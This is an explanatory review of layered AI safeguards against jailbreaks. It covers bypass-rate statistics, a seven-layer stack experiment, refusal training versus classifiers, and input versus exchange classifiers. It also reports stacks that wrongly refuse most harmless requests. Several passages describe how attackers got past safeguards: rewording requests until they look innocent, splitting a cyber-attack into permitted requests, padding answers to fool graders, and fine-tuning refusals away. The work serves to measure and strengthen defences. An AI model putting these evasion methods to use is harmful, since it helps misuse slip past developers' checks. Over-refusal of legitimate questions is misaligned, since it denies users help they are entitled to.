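If layer one misses only one request in 1,000, a tester needs about 50,000 harmful requests to find 50 that get past it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on a stack at Anthropic that faced about 198,000 red-teaming attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. Only one attack got useful answers to more than five of the eight target questions. If an added layer stopped that attack, the exact 95% confidence interval for the new layer's bypass rate on attacks that beat the existing stack would run from 0% to 97.5%.

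The failure correlation is just as hard to estimate when a layer almost never fails. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared a guard model's failures across three repeated attacks on their second model, where the guard missed about 1% of attempts, and found correlations of −0.01, −0.01 and 0.70. They had chosen a weakly protected model for their main experiment so that the layers would fail often enough to compare, and they describe measuring strong safeguards as an open problem.

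Small counts also make it hard to show that two layers fail independently. Yang measured dependence with an odds ratio, which is 1 if failures are independent and higher if they tend to coincide. For a set of fixed rules and one of the judges, the 90% interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02. Yang had planned to call a pair independent only if the whole interval lay between 0.5 and 2, and none of the four pairs of rules and a judge reliably met that standard. For three of them, the test was too small for the interval to fit within that range even if the measured odds ratio had been exactly 1. Yang therefore concluded that the test had detected no correlation, not that the layers were independent.

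Sending more requests of the same kind may not be the best remedy. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how well a test with no harmful results distinguishes a given rate of harm from half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on 520 prompts is 0.07 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is 0.77 times as likely, which is very weak evidence for the lower rate.

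A skilled attack can provide much more evidence per attempt. In one of Kaur's hypothetical examples, a red-teaming campaign succeeds 90% of the time against a weak system and 10% of the time against a strong one. A single failure of that campaign provides as much evidence that the system is strong as a clean result on roughly 4,400 prompts in the rarer-harm case. Those two success rates are hard to know, though, and a campaign that would succeed equally often against both systems provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

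Another partial remedy is to compare the layers' scores instead of their final decisions to block or allow. Cunningham and colleagues ranked about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges by each classifier's score and correlated the ranks. This uses every exchange, including those that both classifiers would have blocked. However, two classifiers might rank most requests differently and still give low scores to the same few dangerous ones.

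### Estimating misses in live traffic

Test requests may not resemble what attackers send to a deployed system, so developers also want to measure bypasses in live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their stack in shadow mode on a month of Anthropic's traffic and found that it would have refused 0.05% of requests. This figure doesn't give a bypass rate, because nobody knows how many of the requests were harmful. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) observes that harmful items a classifier misses look like any other traffic it has passed, and that the classifier alone can't recover them.

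Capture-recapture can estimate how many attacks both layers miss. Ecologists developed the method to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked. Software engineers use it to estimate how many defects two inspectors both overlooked. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the method requires only the number of defects found by the first inspector alone, by the second alone, and by both.

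Suppose two layers run in shadow on the same traffic. Layer one detects 80 harmful requests and layer two detects 60, with 48 in common. Layer two therefore caught 48 of layer one's 80, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all harmful requests, its 60 detections imply a total of 100:

*N* = *n₁n₂*/*m* = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100

Here *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of requests each layer detected, and *m* is the number both detected. Together the layers detected 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 different requests, so both missed an estimated 8.

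The counts must include only true detections, so people need to check the flagged requests first. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), which applies the method to software, shows how false matches inflate the estimate. If layer two had also flagged 20 harmless requests and nobody had removed them, the calculation would give 80 × 80 / 48, or about 133 harmful requests instead of 100.

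A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the layers' detections are independent, and the developer is usually trying to find out whether they are. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a paper on records of deaths at work, notes that this assumption can't be tested directly. If the layers tend to catch the same requests, the overlap is larger than chance would produce and the estimated total is too low. Safeguards are likely to have this problem because well-disguised requests tend to be harder for both layers to catch.

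The error can be large. With a failure correlation of only about 0.2, both layers could have missed 20 requests and the three observed counts would be the same. The number missed by both is the odds ratio times 32 × 12 / 48, where 32 and 12 are the requests that only one layer caught and 48 is the number both caught. An odds ratio of 1 gives 8 missed requests, and 2.5 gives 20. One pair of judges in Yang's test had an odds ratio of 8.5, which would mean 68.

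*Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) proposes assuming a range for the dependence and reporting the resulting range of totals. Here, an odds ratio between 1 and 4 would give between 8 and 32 missed requests, before allowing for sampling error. A third detector can also help. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because assessing the dependence between two requires a third. Even with three detectors, the developer has to assume something about the requests that all of them miss.

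A random sample avoids the problem because selection doesn't depend on whether the first source found a case. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (2023) therefore uses one as the second "capture". For safeguards, people would label randomly chosen requests and check what share of the harmful ones each layer had caught. But if one request in 10,000 is harmful, they would have to read about 100,000 to find ten. They might also miss some of the same well-disguised requests as the layers, which would bring the correlation back.

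## What happened when seven different safeguards were tested together?

People who recommend layering safeguards often assume that each makes unrelated mistakes. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on language models, advises developers to stack guardrails on the grounds that their mistakes are probably uncorrelated. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this assumption by putting seven safeguards around one model.

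The seven safeguards tended to fail on the same harmful aims, largely because some aims were easier to achieve than others whichever safeguard was in place. One safeguard, a guard model, did nearly all the blocking. Adding the other six did not measurably improve protection, but it raised the share of harmless requests that went unanswered from 26% to 83%.

### The layers and the attackers

| Layer | How it works |
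|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | Blocks a request if a stretch of its text looks too improbable |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks a request whose tokens look unusual on the surface |
| Guard model | Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, labels the request and the answer |
| Middle probe | Reads the protected model's activations about halfway through its network |
| Early probe | Reads the activations nearer the start of the network |
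| Refusal-priming prompt | Adds text that makes the model more inclined to refuse |
| Perturbation voting | Changes some characters in several copies of the request, has the model respond to each, and returns a refusal or an answer, whichever is more common |

The two filters, the guard model and the two probes can block a request outright. The refusal-priming prompt and perturbation voting only change what the protected model reads, so any refusal comes from that model. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the filters and probes so that each would flag about 1% of an outside collection of ordinary instructions.

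The stack was first built around Vicuna-7B, and the test was then repeated with Llama-2-7b-chat. Both are open models from 2023 with about 7 billion parameters. Vicuna rarely refuses requests, while Llama-2 refuses readily. The 100 harmful aims came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that pairs each one with a harmless request on a similar subject. Each aim was tried three times, so each layer faced 300 attempts.

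Two automated attackers adapted their requests to the layer they faced. The recombining attacker used trial and error to assemble fluent requests from a fixed pool of sentences, and tried a median of 720 versions per aim. The rewriting attacker, a language model, read the replies and reworded its requests, and tried a median of 24 versions per aim.

### Attacks on each layer separately

The table gives the share of attempts on Vicuna that produced a harmful answer.

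| Layer in place | Recombining attacker | Rewriting attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Perturbation voting | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

Against the recombining attacker, the guard model helped a lot, perturbation voting helped a little, and the other five layers made no detectable difference. The attack succeeded slightly more often with two of those five than against the unprotected model, but that may be because each attack on a protected model started from the requests that the attack on the unprotected model had produced, and then searched further.

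The rewriting attacker got past the guard model about six times as often as the attacker that recombined sentences, with a thirtieth of the attempts. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, this happened because the guard model classified the recombined sentences as a jailbreak attempt, whereas the rewriting attacker changed the request itself until it read as harmless.

The refusal-priming prompt was useless against the recombining attacker but was the strongest of the seven safeguards against the rewriting attacker. Some of that difference must come from the rewriting attacker's smaller budget, since that attacker also succeeded much less often against the unprotected model. Still, a developer who tested only with the recombining attacker would have kept the guard model, expected it to let through 3% of attempts, and discarded the priming prompt.

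The failure correlations give little evidence that the layers share weaknesses. Under the recombining attacker, the correlations for the fifteen pairs that don't include the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Only five pairs exceeded the reference level of 0.62 from repeated attacks on the unprotected model, the highest by 0.026.

That excess is too small to interpret, because the three comparisons between unprotected runs ranged from 0.56 to 0.66 and a typical 95% interval for a pair of layers was 0.34 wide. With intervals that wide, the test could also have missed a modest shared weakness. The rewriting attacker gave the same result from a lower baseline of 0.30 between unprotected runs, with a largest excess of 0.03.

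Pairs that include the guard model had correlations between 0.01 and 0.11 under the recombining attacker. These low values are weak evidence of independence, because the guard model had almost no failures to correlate with those of the other safeguards.

Most of the association among the other fifteen pairs came from differences between the aims. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each aim succeeded against the unprotected model, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. They estimated the share at 83% using a statistical model of difficulty. But the adjustment removed only 48% of the association under the rewriting attacker and 34% on Llama-2.

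The layers' failures still overlap, with unadjusted correlations near 0.6. The likelihood filter and the token-anomaly filter let through 72% and 74% of attempts when attacked separately. If they failed independently, 53% of attempts would have succeeded against both, but 65% did. The comparison with the unprotected model shows only that the experiment doesn't establish that the particular pair of mechanisms causes this overlap.

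Alotaibi and Ahmed had expected to trace the correlation between the seven layers to the model that the layers all surround. Their results can be explained without the shared model, but don't rule it out as a cause. They suggest testing this by giving the model deeper safety training while keeping the layers the same. If the shared model is responsible, the correlation should fall.

### The same requests given to every layer

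Alotaibi and Ahmed next gave every layer the same 800 requests from the recombining attacker. Without safeguards, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 73.5% of them.

The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 requests, while four of the seven layers blocked few or none. The middle probe blocked 30, the token-anomaly filter blocked 7, and the likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none.

The likelihood filter and the early probe therefore have a failure correlation of exactly 1, although one judges how natural the text looks and the other reads numbers inside a network. Each also has a correlation of 1 with the unprotected model. For most pairs in the stack, the correlation is very close to the one between the unprotected model and whichever layer in the pair changes more outcomes. The correlations mostly measure how many outcomes each layer changes at its chosen threshold, and are little help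 in judging whether two mechanisms have different weaknesses.

The middle probe can recognize harm in general. It blocked 89 of the 100 harmful aims when they were typed plainly, and given one harmful and one harmless request from the benchmark, it scores the harmful one higher 93% of the time. But it blocked none of the 300 requests adapted to it, and even the highest-scoring of them fell well below its threshold. Anthropic has reported better results from probes in its own stack.

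The early probe seems to detect topics more than harm. It scores a harmful request above a harmless one 64% of the time, but it distinguishes two collections of harmless text 87% of the time. The two probes had the highest correlation of the fifteen pairs when the safeguards were attacked separately. That correlation is weak evidence of a shared blind spot for harm, because one probe seems to be largely a topic detector and neither blocked any attack adapted to it on Vicuna.

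On Llama-2, the middle probe added little protection, even though it blocked 514 of the 800 shared requests (64%). Llama-2 would have refused nearly all of those requests anyway, so the results with the probe had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the unprotected model.

The token-anomaly filter blocked fewer requests on Llama-2, 295 of 800, but its correlation with the unprotected model was only 0.52. Many of the requests it blocked would have produced harmful answers. But it blocked none of the 100 requests that the attacker had adapted to it. So a safeguard can block many requests and provide almost no protection, and one that stops real attacks can fail once an attacker adapts to it.

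Perturbation voting depends on the model in a different way. Its designers assumed that small changes to an adversarial request would break the attack, so the model would refuse most of the altered copies. This assumption partly held on Vicuna, where voting reduced the rate of harmful answers from 76% to 54% for requests tuned against the unprotected model.

On Llama-2, voting made no clear difference to such requests, which got harmful answers 15% of the time without it and 17% with it. For requests adapted to voting, the rate was 42% without it and 53% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Alotaibi and Ahmed suggest that voting could backfire if small changes disrupt the model's refusals instead of the attack. Most copies would then get an answer, and the vote would return a harmful answer to a request the model would have refused.

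### Attacks on the assembled stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then ran the recombining attacker against the full stack, against the six layers other than the guard model, and against four pairs. They compared each result with a prediction based on the separate attacks on each layer, in which an aim counted as achieved only if the attacker had achieved it against every layer in that stack.

| Layers on Vicuna | Best single layer | Predicted for the stack | Measured |
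|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 64.7% | 47.3% | 57.3% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Middle and early probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle probe and refusal-priming prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly filter and perturbation voting | 65% | 59% | 66% |

None of the four pairs did better than its stronger layer alone. The six layers together did better than the best single layer by about 7 percentage points, but the predicted improvement was about 17.

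The full stack let through 7 of 300 attempts, compared with 9 for the guard model alone. This difference is no evidence that the other six layers helped, but the guard model left so little room for improvement that it isn't good evidence they can't help either. These figures come from the recombining attacker, which the guard model handled well. The other layers would have had more room to help against the rewriting attacker.

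In every row, the attacker did better against the stack than the separate tests predicted. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between layers. That can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears for the likelihood and token-anomaly filters, which only allow or block a request without altering it.

Chance in the attacker's search would produce a gap of about this size on its own. Suppose two layers do nothing at all. An attack on either one succeeds 74% of the time, and so does an attack on both together. But separate runs of the attack have a correlation of 0.62, so the formula for the joint rate gives

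0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

Only 67% of aims would succeed in both runs. The prediction would be 7 points too low with no working safeguard, and the measured gaps for the four pairs are 7 to 9 points. With six layers, an aim counts only if it succeeds in six separate searches, which should lower the prediction further.

Interactions may still contribute, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from chance. Either way, a developer who combines the results of separate attacks will overestimate how safe the stack is.

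Llama-2 gave a similar result. Attacks succeeded 14.7% of the time against the unprotected model and 6.3% of the time against the six-layer stack, compared with the 1.3% expected from the separate tests. The refusal-priming prompt alone let through 5.3%, so the other five layers added no measurable protection. The full stack, which included the guard model, let through none of 300 attempts.

### What the stack did to harmless requests

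Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals on the 100 harmless requests from the benchmark and 400 more from OR-Bench, a test set for excessive refusal. The table shows the results for Vicuna.

| Layers in place | Benchmark requests refused | OR-Bench requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 16% |
| Likelihood filter | 8% | 16% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 8% | 16% |
| Early probe | 15% | 17% |
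| Perturbation voting | 20% | 31% |
| Middle probe | 26% | 25% |
| Guard model | 26% | 35% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 39% | 86% |
| At least one layer, tested separately | 60% | 90% |
| All seven, assembled | 83% | 99.5% |

The layers' separate results suggest that overlap between layers reduces the number of requests a stack wrongly refuses. If the layers' false refusals were independent, 81 of the 100 benchmark requests would have triggered at least one. Only 60 did, because the layers tended to refuse the same requests.

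The assembled stack lost this advantage. It refused all 60 of those requests and another 23 that no layer refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed point to the two layers that change what the model reads. The refusal-priming prompt makes the model more likely to refuse, and perturbation voting then gives it several damaged copies of the request. Together, they can produce refusals that neither causes alone. The probes also read activations that the other layers have already altered. This explanation is plausible, but they don't report removing these layers one at a time to confirm it.

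Adding the guard model to the other six layers raised the share of the benchmark's harmless requests that were refused only from 82% to 83%, but cut the recombining attacker's success rate from 57.3% to 2.3%. A developer choosing among these configurations would do better to start with the guard model and add other layers only if the extra protection justifies the extra refusals.

The thresholds also did not transfer well between kinds of text. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the middle probe to flag about 1% of ordinary instructions, but with it in place, 26% of the benchmark's harmless requests went unanswered, 18 points more than with no layer. Those requests cover subjects similar to the harmful ones, so the two are harder for a probe to distinguish. People who ask legitimate questions about dangerous subjects would face the higher rate.

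Llama-2 on its own refused half of the benchmark's harmless requests. With all seven layers in place, it answered none of the 500 harmless requests in the two sets, so although the stack stopped every attack, it left the chatbot useless for this kind of question.

### How far the results carry

The result for the six-layer stack depends heavily on how the attack and the layers were set up. The first version of the study, from August 2026, used separate attacks to predict that 19% of aims would succeed against those six layers. A direct attack achieved none, because the search found no request that all six would let through. In the November revision, the direct attack succeeded on 57.3% of aims.

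The paper's first version set its thresholds on the same 100 harmless requests it later used to measure false refusals. When the revision reset them on outside text, the attack success rate against the token-anomaly filter rose from 35% to 64%. The revised search also starts from requests produced against the unprotected model and uses blocked attempts as material for new ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that discarding blocked attempts would understate what an attacker can achieve. The zero in the first version therefore showed that one search had failed, and it was poor evidence of what the stack could withstand.

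The conclusion about pairs depends less on how the answers were graded. When a researcher's labels replaced the automated ones for the answers the researcher had reviewed, the correlation between unprotected runs fell from 0.62 to 0.59, and no pair had a higher correlation.

A more serious limit is that most of the layers were weak. Combining two filters that each block nothing gives no protection, as expected. We can infer little from the experiment about stacks with two or three strong layers of different kinds, which the largest developers try to build.

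The models are also small and old, and each attack was a single request. Current systems face people who spread an attack over a long conversation, and developers train their classifiers for particular dangers such as biological weapons. Neither attacker could switch between strategies, as a person might, so the measured success rates are probably too low, though stronger layers could lower them.

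Yang's October 2026 study of safeguards for AI agents is the closest thing to a replication. It responds to the August version, which reported correlations from 0.30 to 0.75 but didn't compare them with repeated attacks on an unprotected model. Yang's six pairs of language-model judges had correlations from 0.33 to 0.60 when a referral to a person counted as a miss. The ranges are similar even though Yang's judges assessed an agent's actions and didn't surround a shared model.

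Yang also tried to determine whether the judges failed together because some commands were hard for all of them or because they shared a specific weakness. If they had a common blind spot for disguised commands, those commands should have defeated two judges at once more often than undisguised commands of similar difficulty. They did so less often, though the comparison included very few cases. Like Alotaibi and Ahmed, Yang concludes that the data can't show why the layers fail together, and advises developers to measure the assembled stack.

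The two studies differ on whether low correlation is achievable. Yang found no detectable correlation between the fixed rules and the judges, and suggests that they differ more in mechanism than any pair in the seven-layer stack. But Yang's test had no adaptive attacker, and in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment the layer that was strongest against one attacker was unremarkable against another.

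## Does an external classifier catch what refusal training misses?

In the seven-layer experiment, a guard model did nearly all the blocking, and the main model it protected rarely refused anything. Large developers, by contrast, start with models that refuse most plainly harmful requests. A classifier around such a model helps only if it stops requests the model would have answered. In tests Anthropic published in January 2025, classifiers stopped more than nine in ten such requests.

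### Two ways to stop the same request

The same model has to help with harmless requests, such as a student's question about cleaning products, and refuse harmful ones, such as a request for help producing a toxic chemical. Training it to refuse more readily tends to make it refuse more of the harmless ones too.

The first few words of a model's answer strongly affect whether it refuses. Each token depends on the text before it, so an answer that opens with an apology tends to remain a refusal, while one that opens with the first step of a procedure tends to continue. Many jailbreaks work by making a helpful opening more likely.

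An answer that opens well can still turn unsafe. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests in which the model sometimes declined the explicit request and then gave closely related practical detail. In one case it wouldn't give a drug dose but explained how to make the injection safer. The graders were deliberately strict and counted many such answers as harmful even when the answers discouraged drug use.

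Refusals also depend on the other text in the model's input. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with no classifiers running. Harmful answers fell from 5.3% without any developer instructions to 0.5% with the standing instructions from Anthropic's own website. A business that builds a product on the model gets the weaker refusals unless it writes similar instructions.

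A classifier has one task, and its developer can retrain it without touching the model. Anthropic made this kind of change to Fable 5 twice in the summer of 2026, first to block more and then to block less. In July it added a classifier to stop a jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic already knew about that technique, so the figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles new ones. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August.

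### What could make the two layers redundant

Refusal training and a classifier usually enforce the same policy, so a harmful project made up of permitted requests can get past both. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to write working attacks on known software flaws. In ten sessions, its testers split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how that type of flaw works. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the real aim. Four of the ten sessions produced a working attack, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. Both layers applied the policy correctly to each request, so a better classifier with the same policy would have let the same requests through.

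Shared training data can have a similar effect. To train their classifiers, Sharma and colleagues gave a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and had it generate new attacks. If a developer used the same attacks for refusal training, both layers would be trained against only those techniques. For biology, OpenAI keeps the two datasets separate to reduce this risk.

A classifier may catch harmful requests that refusal training misses even if it shares a base model with the model it protects, because a model can recognize a harmful request and still answer it. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the research organization FAR.AI compared several companies' models and asked them whether the test requests were harmful. For almost every request about chemical weapons or explosives, every model recognized the harm and declined when the request came without a jailbreak. Many jailbreaks on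 those subjects still worked on two of the models. This suggests that jailbreaks often defeat a model's refusal without removing its ability to recognize harm. A classifier built from the same model could use that ability, unless the jailbreak also hides the harm from the classifier.

Some disguises hide a harmful request from both the model and the classifier. When Sharma and colleagues invited people to attack their classifier-guarded model, one of the two main strategies in the most successful reports was to reword a harmful question until it looked innocent. Rewording gives the model less reason to refuse and the classifier less to detect. None of the successful attacks used well-known jailbreaks that leave the harmful intent in plain view. The other main strategy was to draw out very long answers, which scored well with the automated grader because of their length. Sharma and colleagues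 think many of those answers were much less useful than an unrestricted model's. More than 30 reports contained a substantial answer to the easiest of the ten target questions, but only four contained one to the hardest.

### Why the block rate is the wrong measure

Suppose a tester sends 1,000 harmful requests to a model that refuses 900 of them, and a classifier flags 900 of the same 1,000. That 90% block rate doesn't show how many of the 100 requests the model would answer are among those flagged. The classifier could flag all 100 and eliminate every harmful answer, or it could flag only the 900 that the model refuses anyway and add nothing.

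The classifier's contribution is the product of two rates:

reduction in harmful answers = *P*(model answers harmfully) × *P*(classifier flags | model answers harmfully)

To measure the second rate, the tester sends every request to the model with no classifier running, keeps those that get harmful answers, and runs the classifier on only those. Without this step, the tester can greatly overestimate how much the classifier adds. The activation probe that blocked 64% of the shared requests on Llama-2 added little, because nearly all of them would have failed to get harmful answers without it.

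Models often answer the same request differently, so testers have to sample several answers before deciding that the model refuses it. They also have to run an output classifier on the model's own harmful answers, not on examples that someone else wrote. Finally, they need attacks aimed at the whole stack, because a classifier may easily catch requests designed only to get past refusals.

Outside testers can do this only if the developer gives them the kind of access that SecureBio had to GPT-6.2 Astra.

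### The January 2025 comparison

Sharma and colleagues published the first large comparison of a model with and without classifiers. They randomly sampled 10% of the prompts that people had used to attack an early version of their system and ran the sample on four configurations of Claude. They counted an attack as successful if the answer had at least half as much relevant detail as one from a model without safety training.

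| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No refusal training or classifiers | about 16% |
| Refusal training only | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

Refusal training stopped about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Together, the two classifiers stopped about 96% of the rest. Both came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they were protecting, so sharing a base model did not make them redundant.

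The success rate was low even with no safeguards because the attackers had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the system. Their prompts also make refusal training look weaker than it is in general, because people who attack a guarded model make few plain requests, which refusal training handles well. The early system achieved its 0.5%, but it also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site.

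An improved version of the classifiers reduced the refusal rate to about 1.74% and let through even fewer of the sampled attacks. But nobody had designed those attacks to beat the new version, so it may be less robust than the result suggests.

The second test used a separate pair of classifiers that Sharma and colleagues trained to block information about chemical weapons. They fine-tuned these from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and placed them around a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test set contained 5,681 automatically assembled jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training. Sharma and colleagues kept only attempts that got harmful information from a model without safety training.

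Refusal training alone stopped 14% of the attempts, close to its share in the first test, and the other 86% succeeded. With the classifiers added, fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded. If all of those were among the 86%, the classifiers caught at least 94% of what refusal training missed.

This version also wrongly refused far fewer requests. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 conversations. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more compute than running it alone.

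Both tests add classifiers to a model that already has refusal training, so they measure only what the classifiers add. Measuring what refusal training adds would require putting the same classifiers around a model without it. Neither test used an attacker who adjusted each attempt to the final set of classifiers, and some attempts in the second test were aimed only at classifier-guarded systems in general.

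### How developers divide the work in 2026

Anthropic now relies on refusal training for a broad range of harms and uses its strictest classifiers for a few dangerous subjects. The November 2026 release keeps Fable public and Mythos restricted. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's strong safeguards cover biology and cybersecurity, and organizations with beneficial uses in those fields can apply for Mythos.

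This division suits cybersecurity, where the same request can be legitimate or criminal depending on who is doing the work and with whose permission. Anthropic gives the example of penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its systems. A model can't reliably determine identity or permission from the text, so the refusal training leaves it willing to do a lot of security work, and the classifiers withhold that work from the general public. OpenAI handles part of the same problem inside the model, by having it refuse more for accounts it considers risky.

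Tests of the September 2026 models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, show how much of the cyber protection comes from classifiers. With the classifiers off, Mythos 5.1 turned known browser crashes into working attacks in 245 of 250 trials, so its refusal training did almost nothing to prevent this kind of work. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently on all its tests of cyber capability, and a less capable model took over. Because the model had already shown it would do the tasks, this is close to the right test of what a classifier adds. But the tasks were undisguised, and a jailbreak would be harder to catch.

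Anthropic also tested the cyber classifiers on a set of harmful examples, and they flagged essentially all of them. This result can't be combined with the 5.3% of harmful answers from the model alone to estimate how many requests would get past both layers. The two figures come from different requests, and most of the 16 policy areas in the refusal test are unrelated to cybersecurity.

Attacks on the complete system give a better idea of the protection users encounter. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 with 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. A test like this can't show which layer stopped the attacker on the other 198 questions.

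FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison has the same limitation but covers four companies. An experienced red-teamer assembled 500 jailbreaks from common techniques, and a program assembled another 1,000 at random. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful aims in one subject.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert ones |
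|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding a universal jailbreak for either of the first two models costs at least about $14,000, compared with an estimated $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and $58 for Grok 4.5. These estimates assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target's responses and tend to work better against strong safeguards.

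FAR.AI attributes the success of the first two models to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. That is plausible, since Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced such stacks in mid-2025. But the companies also differ in how they train refusals, and the testers saw only the responses returned through each company's interface. The comparison is good evidence that some complete systems are much harder to jailbreak than others, but weak evidence that classifiers account for the difference.

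### Which layer survives a change

Even if two layers stop the same requests today, one of them may disappear while the other remains.

| Change | Refusal training | External text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| A customer fine-tunes a hosted model | may weaken or disappear | keeps working |
| The developer releases the weights | stays until someone trains it away | stays behind unless the new operator installs it |
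| The developer replaces the model | may get better or worse | can carry over |
| The developer approves a user for restricted work | stays | may be off or less strict |

Fine-tuning a model on even a small number of harmful examples can remove much of its tendency to refuse, and training on harmless examples sometimes weakens refusals too. If the developer still hosts the model, the developer's text classifiers continue to check requests and answers, and the customer's fine-tuning doesn't change those classifiers. A probe is less reliable here because fine-tuning can change the model activations it uses.

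External classifiers on the developer's servers offer no protection once the weights are released, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. The downloaded model still has its refusals at first, but the user can remove those too, or interfere directly with how the model generates text.

Replacing a model can accidentally weaken refusals. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 without added instructions or classifiers, it handled long conversations about biological weapons, violent extremism and surveillance worse than its predecessor. Anthropic released it with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so protection against biological misuse did not depend entirely on the new model's refusals.

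For approved users, a program relaxes the classifiers, so preventing harmful answers depends more on refusal training. Mythos 5.1 still refused openly malicious coding tasks about as often as other recent Claude models. But across all policy areas, 5.3% of its answers to harmful requests were harmful, compared with 2.9% for Mythos 5. The classifiers can compensate for this decline only in the subjects they cover and only for users who still have them.

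## Is it better to screen requests and answers separately or together?

In January 2025, Anthropic tested an input classifier paired with an output classifier. A year later, it reported replacing the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with its request. Red-teamers found serious failures about half as often per attempt with the exchange classifier, but they found so few in total that the difference could be due to chance. The way certain disguises work is a stronger reason to read requests and answers together than this difference is.

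### What an input classifier can't know

An input classifier screens a request before the model writes anything, so no harmful text can reach the user during screening. But it has to predict how the model will respond, and different models can respond differently to the same request.

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and had another language model judge the answers. The source datasets labeled 53% of the prompts malicious, but only 509 prompts (8.5%) drew a harmful answer from at least one model. Of those, 159 drew a harmful answer from just one model and 18 from all seven. A classifier that reads only the prompt and doesn't know which model will answer can't distinguish these cases.

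Mishra and colleagues conclude that blocking every harmful-looking prompt mostly blocks safe conversations. Their conclusion probably overstates how much this hurts legitimate users. If a model would have refused a harmful request anyway, the person loses little when a filter blocks it first. More than four in five of the prompts labeled malicious were also prompt injections, which are meant to override a system's instructions and may not contain a dangerous request.

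Their comparison of classifiers with and without the answer is more useful. They trained five classifiers on complete exchanges, then tested them with the answer shown and with it hidden. For four of the five, 46% to 49% of flags were correct when the answer was hidden, and 58% to 64% when it was shown. For the fifth, Llama Guard 3, the share rose from 7% to 75%. A classifier trained on requests alone might do better than these did with the answer hidden.

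### Why a fast input filter can't catch everything

For some models, no fast input filter can work at all. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved this using a time-lock puzzle, a problem that takes a long, predictable time to solve unless you created it. The classic puzzle asks for

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

where *n* is the product of two large primes. Someone who knows only *n* has to square *r* over and over, *t* times, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the previous result. The person who chose the primes can use them to shrink the exponent and finish quickly.

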